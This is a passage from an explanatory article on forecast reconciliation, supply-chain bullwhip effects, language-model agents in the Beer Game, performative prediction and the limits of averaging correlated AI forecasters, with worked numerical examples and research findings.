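| MinT | 1.033 | 0.672 | 1.321 | 0.605 |

Reconciliation barely changed AutoETS's accuracy. MinT improved LightGBM's accuracy at every level that Sprangers and colleagues report. Bottom-up reconciliation improved LightGBM's forecast of the company total but raised its error for departments from 1.149 to 5.694, because small errors on thousands of products accumulated when the forecasts were added together. These results come from a single test on one 28-day period, with untuned models and a version of MinT that ignores correlations between errors. The researchers work for the company that makes the software, although they also published the unfavorable results.

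Correlations are hard to estimate from a short history. Li and colleagues reconciled forecasts for 63 monthly series of Australian unemployment, broken down by state and by length of job search. For these series, Σ has 2,016 distinct entries, which they had to estimate from roughly 130 months of data. A standard version of MinT reduced the typical error by 23% for the series grouped by length of search and by 5% for states, but increased it by 29% for the national total. Every method they tried increased the error for the national total, by between 9% and 71% relative to the original forecast. On a smaller set of 23 electricity series, the same version of MinT improved forecasts at every level, though by only 0.3% for the total.

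MinT can also produce negative sales forecasts. If head office forecasts sales of 100 and its two stores forecast 108 and 2, MinT with equal variances changes the smaller store's forecast to −1.33. Di Fonzo and Girolimetto raise the same problem for a related method. A company would have to add a rule that forecast sales can't fall below zero.

### Shared bias and shaded forecasts

Reconciliation works only on the gap between forecasts, so it can't correct an error that leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose everyone in the two-store company overlooks a coming rainy week, which makes each store's forecast 10 too high and head office's 20 too high. If they had allowed for the rain, head office would have forecast 80 and the stores 50 and 40, which also leaves a gap of 10. MinT makes the same adjustments either way, so the reconciled total still includes the full excess of 20.

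It is also vulnerable to *forecast shading*, which means misreporting what you expect in order to gain something. The store managers in the fan example did this to avoid blame, and a product manager may forecast high to win a larger budget. A salesperson whose bonus depends on beating the forecast has a reason to forecast low.

With the equal-variance weights, if store 1's manager adds 9 units to an honest forecast, that store's reconciled forecast rises by 6 and store 2's falls by 3. If the company uses these forecasts to allocate stock, the honest manager loses stock to the dishonest one and has a reason to exaggerate too. If both managers add 9, each store's reconciled forecast is 3 too high.

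The usual estimate of Σ won't reveal this exaggeration, because it subtracts each forecast's average error before calculating the variance. A manager who always adds 9 units therefore seems as reliable as an honest one. The company could subtract the manager's average past error before reconciling, but this works only while the exaggeration stays constant, and a manager who notices the correction can add more. The company would probably do better to remove the motive, for instance by no longer using one number as both a forecast and a claim on stock.

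### Sales and operations planning

Many manufacturers and retailers settle these disagreements through *sales and operations planning*, a routine in which departments agree on one plan, usually every month. Sales and marketing staff first prepare a demand forecast. Operations staff compare it with stock, capacity and suppliers' delivery times, and finance staff compare the expected revenue with the budget. Managers from these departments try to resolve the conflicts and pass the rest to senior executives. The plan usually covers families of products, not single items, over the next year or more.

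Managers who meet can use reasons as well as numbers. In the two-store example, they might discover that both stores have counted the same order for 10 units from one large customer, so the right total would be 100. Or they might discover that store 1's staff expect a local festival that head office hasn't heard about, in which case 110 would be better. MinT would give the same answer in both cases, because the past errors are the same. The managers may also notice that a forecast will change demand, for instance by triggering a discount.

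But discussion gives an advantage to senior and persuasive people. A sales director may argue for 110 because the budget requires it, which confuses a forecast (what the company expects to sell) with a target (what it would like to sell). People also can't go through 42,840 series in a meeting. A sensible compromise is to have software reconcile all the forecasts and people discuss the largest adjustments and any new information. If each department records its forecast before the meeting, the company can check later whether the discussion made the numbers more accurate.

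### Forecasts of related events

Organizations also forecast events, and their forecasts of related events must be logically consistent. Suppose a retailer's legal team asks an AI forecaster how likely a new import tariff is by June and gets 50%, while its purchasing team asks how likely the tariff is by December and gets 40%. Any tariff that starts by June has also started by December, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. If each team relies on its own forecast, the legal team might prepare for the tariff while the purchasing team keeps ordering from abroad.

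In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure this kind of inconsistency with imaginary bets. If someone's probabilities are incoherent, a gambler who treats them as prices can place a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, that makes a profit whatever happens. They asked 15 language models about the next day's returns on 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session, as when different users ask them. One model gave a 40.00% probability that a return would fall in one range and 38.33% that it would fall in the adjacent range, but 81.67% that it would fall in either. A gambler could bet on each range and against the combined one. The payouts would cancel, leaving a certain profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

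The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models were less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding summary statistics about past returns to the prompt made its answers more coherent, adding a relevant news headline made them less coherent, and adding irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. Two departments could therefore get conflicting probabilities from the same model just by describing their situations differently.

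### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that some measures of consistency correlate strongly with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), that work found substantial inconsistency even in models that reason at length before they answer. Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 between their models' rankings on coherence and on accuracy, though some of those models may have seen the stock returns in training, which could distort their accuracy scores.

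This makes consistency useful for comparing forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. But consistent probabilities, like consistent sales forecasts, can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models also doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate, since more capable models may be better at both.

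*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, 1,587 forecasting questions and access to news searches. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite or a broader version of the same event, and had GPT-5.1 answer those as well. They then trained a smaller language model to read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the probabilities together. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

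Other methods achieved perfect consistency with less benefit. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set, much as equal-variance MinT does with sales, improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. For the tariff, this would replace 50% and 40% with 45% for both dates, regardless of which forecast had better evidence. A language model without the special training also made the forecasts fully consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Averaging ten separate answers to the same question improved the score by 6.6% but left many inconsistencies.

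The reasoning seems to have mattered most. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and left only the questions and probabilities, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. But their method is expensive to run on large sets of questions, and somebody has to tell it which questions are related. In the tariff example, that person would need to know that both the legal and purchasing teams had asked.

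## What happens when automated systems act on each other's forecasts

A retailer's forecast of fan sales can affect those sales, whereas its forecast of an import tariff doesn't affect whether the tariff starts. Suppose head office forecasts a weak week for fans. The pricing software cuts the price, and sales rise. The ordering agent treats the higher sales as stronger demand and buys more stock. When the discount ends, sales fall, the new stock piles up, and the pricing software cuts the price again. Each system is now working from data that the other's actions have changed.

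### The $23.7 million book

Two Amazon sellers created a simple loop of this kind in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen kept checking, and both sellers raised their prices every day, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

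One seller, profnath, always charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other, bordeebook, charged about 127% of profnath's (The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives both figures). Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* quotes Eisen's more exact multiplier for bordeebook, 1.270589, which fits the first two prices. Each time both sellers updated, they multiplied the price by

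0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

This raises the price by 26.8% per round, doubling it about every three rounds. Ten rounds take it from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million, the peak reached on 18 April.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. But profnath's discount was so small that any markup above 0.17% would have made prices grow without limit, and neither seller had set a maximum. On 19 April profnath cut its price to $106.23. AskWoody reports that bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. If both rules had stayed on, the price would have returned to two million dollars in about 41 more rounds.

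### The bullwhip effect

The bullwhip effect can be hard to notice because each company in a supply chain sees only orders that seem a little erratic. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after studying orders for Pampers, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Families bought diapers at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble fluctuated even more.

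Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang explained the effect in 1997 without assuming that anyone was careless. When sales rise, a company raises its forecast and orders extra stock. Companies also combine small orders into large batches, so their suppliers get one big order and then none for weeks. Discounts make customers buy early and then stop buying for a while. Finally, if a supplier rations a scarce product in proportion to orders, its customers ask for more than they need, much as the store managers did when they exaggerated their forecasts to get stock. Chen and colleagues count long delivery times as a separate cause because delays magnify the effect of every change in a forecast.

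Forecasting can amplify changes in demand as orders move up a supply chain. Suppose a store normally sells 100 fans a week, and deliveries take two weeks. It aims to have two weeks' worth of sales in stock or on order, based on its average over the last five weeks. One week it sells 150. The average rises by 10 and the target by 20, so the store orders 170 fans: 150 to replace those it sold and 20 to reach the new target. Five weeks later, the unusual week drops out of the average, and the store orders only 80. A warehouse that applies the same rule to the store's order of 170 will order 198 from the factory. The 50 extra sales therefore lead the store to order 70 extra fans and the warehouse to order 98 extra.

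More generally, let L be the delivery time and p the number of past periods in the average. The order is then (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand that has just left the average. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, the variances of the two terms add up, and

variance of orders / variance of demand = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) proved that this is a lower bound when the company also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors. With L = 2 and p = 5, the variance of orders is at least 2.12 times that of sales. A 20-period average lowers the bound to 1.22, but the company then takes longer to notice a lasting change in demand. If the company never changed its target, the ratio would be 1. The model allows the company to return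 surplus stock for free, which few suppliers would accept, but simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this assumption matters little.

When each company sees only the orders from the company below it, the bound multiplies from stage to stage. For three stages like the one above, it is 2.12³, or 9.53. If all three companies see customers' actual purchases, their delivery times add up instead, so L is 6 and the bound is 6.28. Sharing sales data therefore helps, but much of the problem remains because every stage still updates a forecast and waits for deliveries.

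### AI agents in the Beer Game

The *Beer Game*, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, puts four players in charge of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player decides how much beer to order from the next stage up, and the factory decides how much to make. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed but not delivered costs $1. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This change alone often causes shortages, panic ordering and then large surpluses.

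In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. The best agents averaged $652 in costs over 20 weeks, 80% below the students' average of $3,207. These agents had a limited budget and received current customer demand from an orchestrator that made no decisions itself. They used a small Qwen model, listed as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results.

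The 80% figure overstates the agents' advantage over a typical student team, because a few games with very high costs raised the students' average. The median team's cost was $1,735 and the best team's was $695.50. The best agents' cost was 62% lower than the median team's but only 6% lower than the best team's. GPT-5 mini agents without a budget or shared data averaged $2,142, which is below the students' average but above their median.

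Average costs also don't show how much the agents' results differed between games. Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times, for 25 weeks each time, with the same customer demand and the same instructions. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of total cost divided by its average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
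| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the *agent bullwhip*. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week within one game, while the agent bullwhip concerns how much the same company's order for the same week varies across many identical games. The retailer agent's orders were nearly the same in every game, but the variation increased from wholesaler to distributor to factory, and it also grew as the games went on. It remained even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

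A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but runs still differed widely. They argue that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy. An agent that overreacts to a shortage, or fails to count the beer already on its way, will make the same mistake in most of its 100 answers.

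Their mathematical model suggests a second reason. If each agent's decisions contain random noise of equal size, and the supply chain multiplies variance by 2.12 at each stage, the variance of the factory's orders across identical games is at least 17 times the retailer's. Taking the most frequent answer might halve the noise at every stage, but the factory's variance would still be at least 17 times the retailer's. Upstream orders would become steady only if the noise were very close to zero.

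### Training, limits and shared information

The first of two changes that worked was reinforcement learning, in which the model played many simulated games and learned to favor decisions that led to lower costs than in other games. All four agents then used copies of this model, which cut the average cost by 40% and the highest cost by more than half. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the agents did worse than with no training.

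Long and colleagues conclude that training needs cost data from the whole supply chain. But their best training method also judged each decision by the costs of the company making it. It differed by training a single model on experience from all four positions, so the pooled experience may matter more than a shared goal. Separate firms might struggle to arrange even that, because they would have to let competitors' suppliers or customers learn from their records.

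The second change was to limit each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. This cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45% without any training, because an agent that overreacted could no longer place an enormous order. A real company would find the limit harder to set, since it doesn't know total demand in advance. If customers started buying three times as much, the limit would stop the agents from meeting that demand.

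The evidence on shared information is less consistent. Sharing current customer demand helped every model that Long and colleagues tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Sharing data on stock and deliveries often made the swings larger.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (April 2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, came to the opposite conclusion about stock data. They told agents about inventories and unfilled orders throughout the supply chain, and orders became steadier in every type of team. They used different models, and demand in their game varied randomly between zero and eight cases instead of jumping once. A company can't assume from either study that more data will help its own agents, so it should test each addition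 separately.

Jiang and colleagues mainly compared uniform teams with mixed ones. The weaker agents used DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1, and the stronger ones used DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5. Each type of team played 32 games of 20 periods, and the bullwhip effect appeared in all of them. Replacing all four agents with stronger ones reduced costs. But without shared information, replacing only the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's own costs and raised the total for the supply chain. A stronger retailer agent helped moderately, probably because only the retailer saw real customer demand. Stronger agents in the other roles were responding to orders that were already distorted.

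Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but their game gave each participant the goal of minimizing its own costs, so this result may come from the instructions. More tellingly, their statistical analysis of the orders showed that agents of every type gave too little weight to beer still in transit, as human players do. A simple formula that tracked recent demand and subtracted the beer in transit produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. For routine orders, a company should probably compare an AI agent with such a formula before comparing it with students.

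*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, including one on the bullwhip effect, with language models in place of the human participants. The models often reproduced the average effects but not the spread of people's answers. An organization that tests a new ordering system on simulated employees could therefore miss the few people whose extreme orders cause most of the damage.

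### Sharing how a decision would change

In most of these games, agents exchanged only orders. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had agents also exchange *sensitivities*, statements of how a decision would change if conditions changed. A retailer agent might order 120 cases and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. It might also note that the current spike seems temporary. Neighboring agents combine these messages to adjust their target stock and the size of their next order.

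Sharing the sensitivities along with the order gives the supplier part of the retailer's decision rule as well as its decision. The supplier can't tell from the order alone whether the retailer expects 120 to be the new normal. With the sensitivities, it can prepare for the next few weeks without treating one large order as a trend.

Chopra and colleagues compared this protocol with a version in which agents sent each other their orders and free-form reasons. Customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. The protocol reduced the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of ten or more. Agents did slightly better when they expressed sensitivities in words than in numbers, which resulted in a cost of $4,680. Agents in the comparison version also explained their orders, so the improvement must come from the form of the messages or the way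 the protocol combines them.

The protocol also delayed a collapse in fish stocks when 12 agents ran competing fishing companies, keeping the stock above a critical level for two more seasons. But Chopra and colleagues ran each set-up only three to five times, which is very few given how much results can vary between identical Beer Games. They used a single model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, and assumed that agents report their sensitivities honestly. A retailer that wants priority in a shortage could exaggerate how much it would order, just as it could exaggerate a forecast.

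### When repeated retraining settles

A company can try to escape these loops by retraining its forecasting model on new data. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. They used the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Suppose the retailer's pricing software discounts fans when the forecast is low, so that a forecast of f leads to average weekly sales of 16,000 − 0.6f. If the forecast is 12,000, the stores sell 8,800 fans. The company retrains the model, which now forecasts 8,800, and the stores sell 10,720. After the next retraining they sell 9,568. The forecasts are approaching 10,000, the only forecast that comes true when the company acts on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

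If the software reacts twice as strongly, sales are 22,000 − 1.2f. A forecast of 10,000 would still come true, but the company will never arrive at it by retraining. Starting from 10,500, the forecasts go to 9,400, then 10,720, then 9,136, and the error grows by a fifth each time. In this example, the forecasts settle only if changing the forecast by one fan changes sales by less than one fan. The Amazon sellers' prices kept rising for a similar reason, since each round multiplied them by more than 1.

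For more complicated models, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the model's loss (its measure of error), and β is the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Retraining settles if people and systems react weakly to the model's predictions and one model clearly fits the data best. The result assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and enough data at each retraining.

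A stable forecast can still be bad for the company. Suppose customers want 10,000 fans but the retailer forecasts 6,000 and stocks that many. It sells all 6,000, so the forecast looks perfect. Retraining on the sales records will never correct it, because they omit the 4,000 fans that customers wanted but couldn't buy. To detect this unmet demand, the retailer has to record when its shelves are empty, or sometimes stock more than the forecast calls for.

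When a company uses several forecasting models, testing each one alone can miss errors that grow when the models are retrained together. Suppose the retailer also sells air coolers, and a low forecast for either product triggers a discount that draws customers away from the other. Raising the fan forecast by 100 lowers fan sales by 60 and raises cooler sales by 50. Raising the cooler forecast by 100 likewise lowers cooler sales by 60 and raises fan sales by 50. If the company holds one forecast fixed and retrains the other, the retrained forecast's error shrinks by 40% each time. If it instead retrains both together, starting with a fan forecast 100 too high and a cooler forecast 100 too low, the next fan forecast will be 110 too low and the next cooler forecast 110 too high. The errors will keep growing by 10% with each retraining.

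In 2022, Adhyyan Narang and colleagues extended the theory to this situation and showed that the models still settle when all the forecasters retrain, provided the models' combined effect on the data is weak enough. Whether they settle can also depend on timing. In the fan and cooler example, the errors would shrink if the retailer retrained one model, waited for new sales data, and then retrained the other.

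### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets contain many more automated systems than a retailer does, and those systems react within fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points below its previous close and then recovered much of the loss within minutes. The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their explanation that September.

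In their account, traders were already nervous when a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

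An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But many firms' systems for trading individual shares had paused because of the sudden price movements, which left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. A few traded for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their levels before the crash.

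The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund company. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and that the company had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with *spoofing*, or misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the next year. But when Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the full record of orders, they concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' explanation was consistent with the data.

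There is fairly good evidence that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues reached that conclusion after studying trading records from the day, but they also concluded that the firms' response to the selling made the crash worse. The exchange's safeguard didn't depend on knowing who started it. The safeguard stopped trading because the next trades would have moved the price too far, and the pause gave other buyers and sellers time to return.

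## Combining many judgments into one decision

The systems in the examples so far mostly acted on their own forecasts. A company can also ask several systems the same question and combine their answers before anyone acts. The simplest method is to average the forecasts, in the hope that the ones that are too high offset the ones that are too low.

### What an average is worth

Suppose n models forecast next week's fan sales. Each is right on average and has an error variance of σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², so

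variance of the average's error = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²)/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ten models and ρ = 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.64σ². The average of k independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/k, so the ten models are equivalent to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent ones. A hundred such models would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

Votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models each system's answer as depending on a hidden normal variable, where any two systems' variables have correlation ρ. If each system is right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.6, the paper's formula implies that adding more systems can't reduce the majority's error rate below about 14%. The limit is about 3% if ρ = 0.2 and zero if the errors are independent.

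### Weights and pooling

An average can give better forecasters more weight. For two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ1 and σ2, Bates and Granger's formula gives the first a weight of

w = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2)/(σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

and the second a weight of 1 − w. Suppose σ1 = 1 and σ2 = 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the better forecast gets 80% of the weight. At a correlation of 0.5 it gets all of it, because the weaker forecast adds nothing. At 0.8 it gets 133% and the weaker forecast gets −33%, which subtracts some of the error they share. As in reconciliation, though, ρ is hard to estimate from a short history, and a bad estimate can make the combination worse than either forecast. Economists have so often found a plain average hard to beat that they call this the *forecast combination puzzle*.

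When the judgments are probabilities, the organization must also choose how to average them. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling*, in its most common form for yes-or-no events, averages their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. If one AI forecaster gives a 99% chance that a supplier will deliver on time and another gives 50%, linear pooling gives 74.5% and logarithmic pooling gives 91%. Logarithmic pooling gives extreme forecasts more influence, so it suits forecasters who are very confident only when they have good reason to be.

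If both forecasters say 80%, either kind of average is 80%, which may be too cautious. Suppose both started from even odds and each then found separate evidence that raised the odds to 4 to 1. Together the evidence raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had instead read the same delivery notice, 80% would be right. The company can't tell which case it is in from the two forecasts alone, so it has to know where its forecasters get their information.

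It can also learn the weights from past questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, did this for pairs drawn from 70 AI forecasters, using real events from ForecastBench, a public test. The weights didn't have to add up to 1. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered the same questions, and tested whether two weaker forecasters together could match the strongest one in their group. The table covers 1,121 pairs, scored by the Brier score.

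| Pooling rule | Pairs that did at least as well as both members | Pairs that did at least as well as the group's strongest forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 95.7% | 28.1% |
| Logarithmic, learned weights | 91.2% | 7.5% |
| Linear, equal weights | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 61.5% | 4.6% |

Peng and colleagues emphasize that in 11 of the 16 groups, some pair of weaker forecasters, combined with learned linear weights, matched or beat the strongest one. Larger pools barely helped, with the count at 12 groups for three forecasters and 11 for four or five. But they identified the successful pairs from the test results, which a company wouldn't have when choosing its forecasters. The 28.1% is a better guide to what an arbitrary pair would achieve. They also split the questions at random, so the training half could contain events closely related to those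 in the test half.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

AI models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance, even though the companies that build them compete. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

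Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An organization may therefore lose diversity by upgrading every model on its panel. Some of this agreement occurs because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, but it harms a vote as much as agreement caused by shared training.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula for averages to measure how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors on 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the majority vote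 was less accurate than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by a statistical model of each judge's errors, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because their errors were correlated. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

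Law questions have clearer answers, but voting still did worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. But identifying the best model requires marked answers, so a company with no marked test of its own may prefer a panel to avoid the risk of picking one of the worse models.

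*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors in models' rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. When one model answers the same question repeatedly, its answers scatter almost independently around its own average. But that average is often wrong, and different models' averages tend to be wrong in the same direction. The errors in these averages have a correlation of 0.83 between models, or 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustments for extreme items. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore removes the random variation but not the error in the model's own average, and including other models removes only some of that error.

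Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model, so the correlation reflects chance in the outcomes as well as shared mistakes. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

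### Combining AI forecasters with each other and with people

Despite these correlations, AI ensembles can do well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The comparison covered only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging ten forecasts from an AI system was much more accurate than using one, though forecasts after the first few added little. A supervising agent that investigated why the forecasts disagreed then improved on the average.

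An exact identity explains when averaging helps. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Averaging their forecasts gives 75%, which has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 comes from their disagreement. The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, but it can easily be larger than the best forecaster's, as it is here.

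In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They used 113 questions about events from mid-2025. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, although it was only the third most accurate model. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. These differences are small for so few questions, and they report no confidence intervals.

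Adding people should help if they make different mistakes from AI models, but the results depend on how the two work together. In a forecasting tournament about new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined the predictions of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combination did worse than the model alone, as did every larger group tested, including one with all the humans and models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant's help. These findings are compatible because a person can reject an assistant's bad advice, while an average includes even weak forecasts.

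### When everyone uses the same model

Correlated errors matter even when nobody combines the answers. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces.

For example, two divisions of a company each hire one of the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each division's interviewers have a 50% chance of ranking her first, independently of the other's, and otherwise rank her last. A screening model has a 70% chance of ranking her first and otherwise ranks her last. The divisions pick in random order. If both use interviewers, the second division can hire her when the first overlooks her, so the company gets her 75% of the time. If both use the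 model, they share one ranking, so the second division overlooks her whenever the first does, and the company gets her only 70% of the time.

Each division still has a reason to use the model. If the other uses interviewers, switching to the model raises a division's own chance of hiring her from 37.5% to 52.5%. If the other uses the model, switching raises it from 32.5% to 35%. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with a 35% chance, down from 37.5%. The company has its best chance of hiring her, 85%, if one division uses the model and the other uses interviewers, but head office would have to impose that.

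Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The figure would have been 0.3% if the firms had picked interviewees at random, though some of the applicants the models excluded were presumably poor candidates. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms hired the best people when each used one of five recent models, each from a different AI company. They did worse with models chosen at random from all 20, whose errors were less correlated but more frequent.

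The size of the danger is in dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the welfare lost in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models.

### The case for diversity

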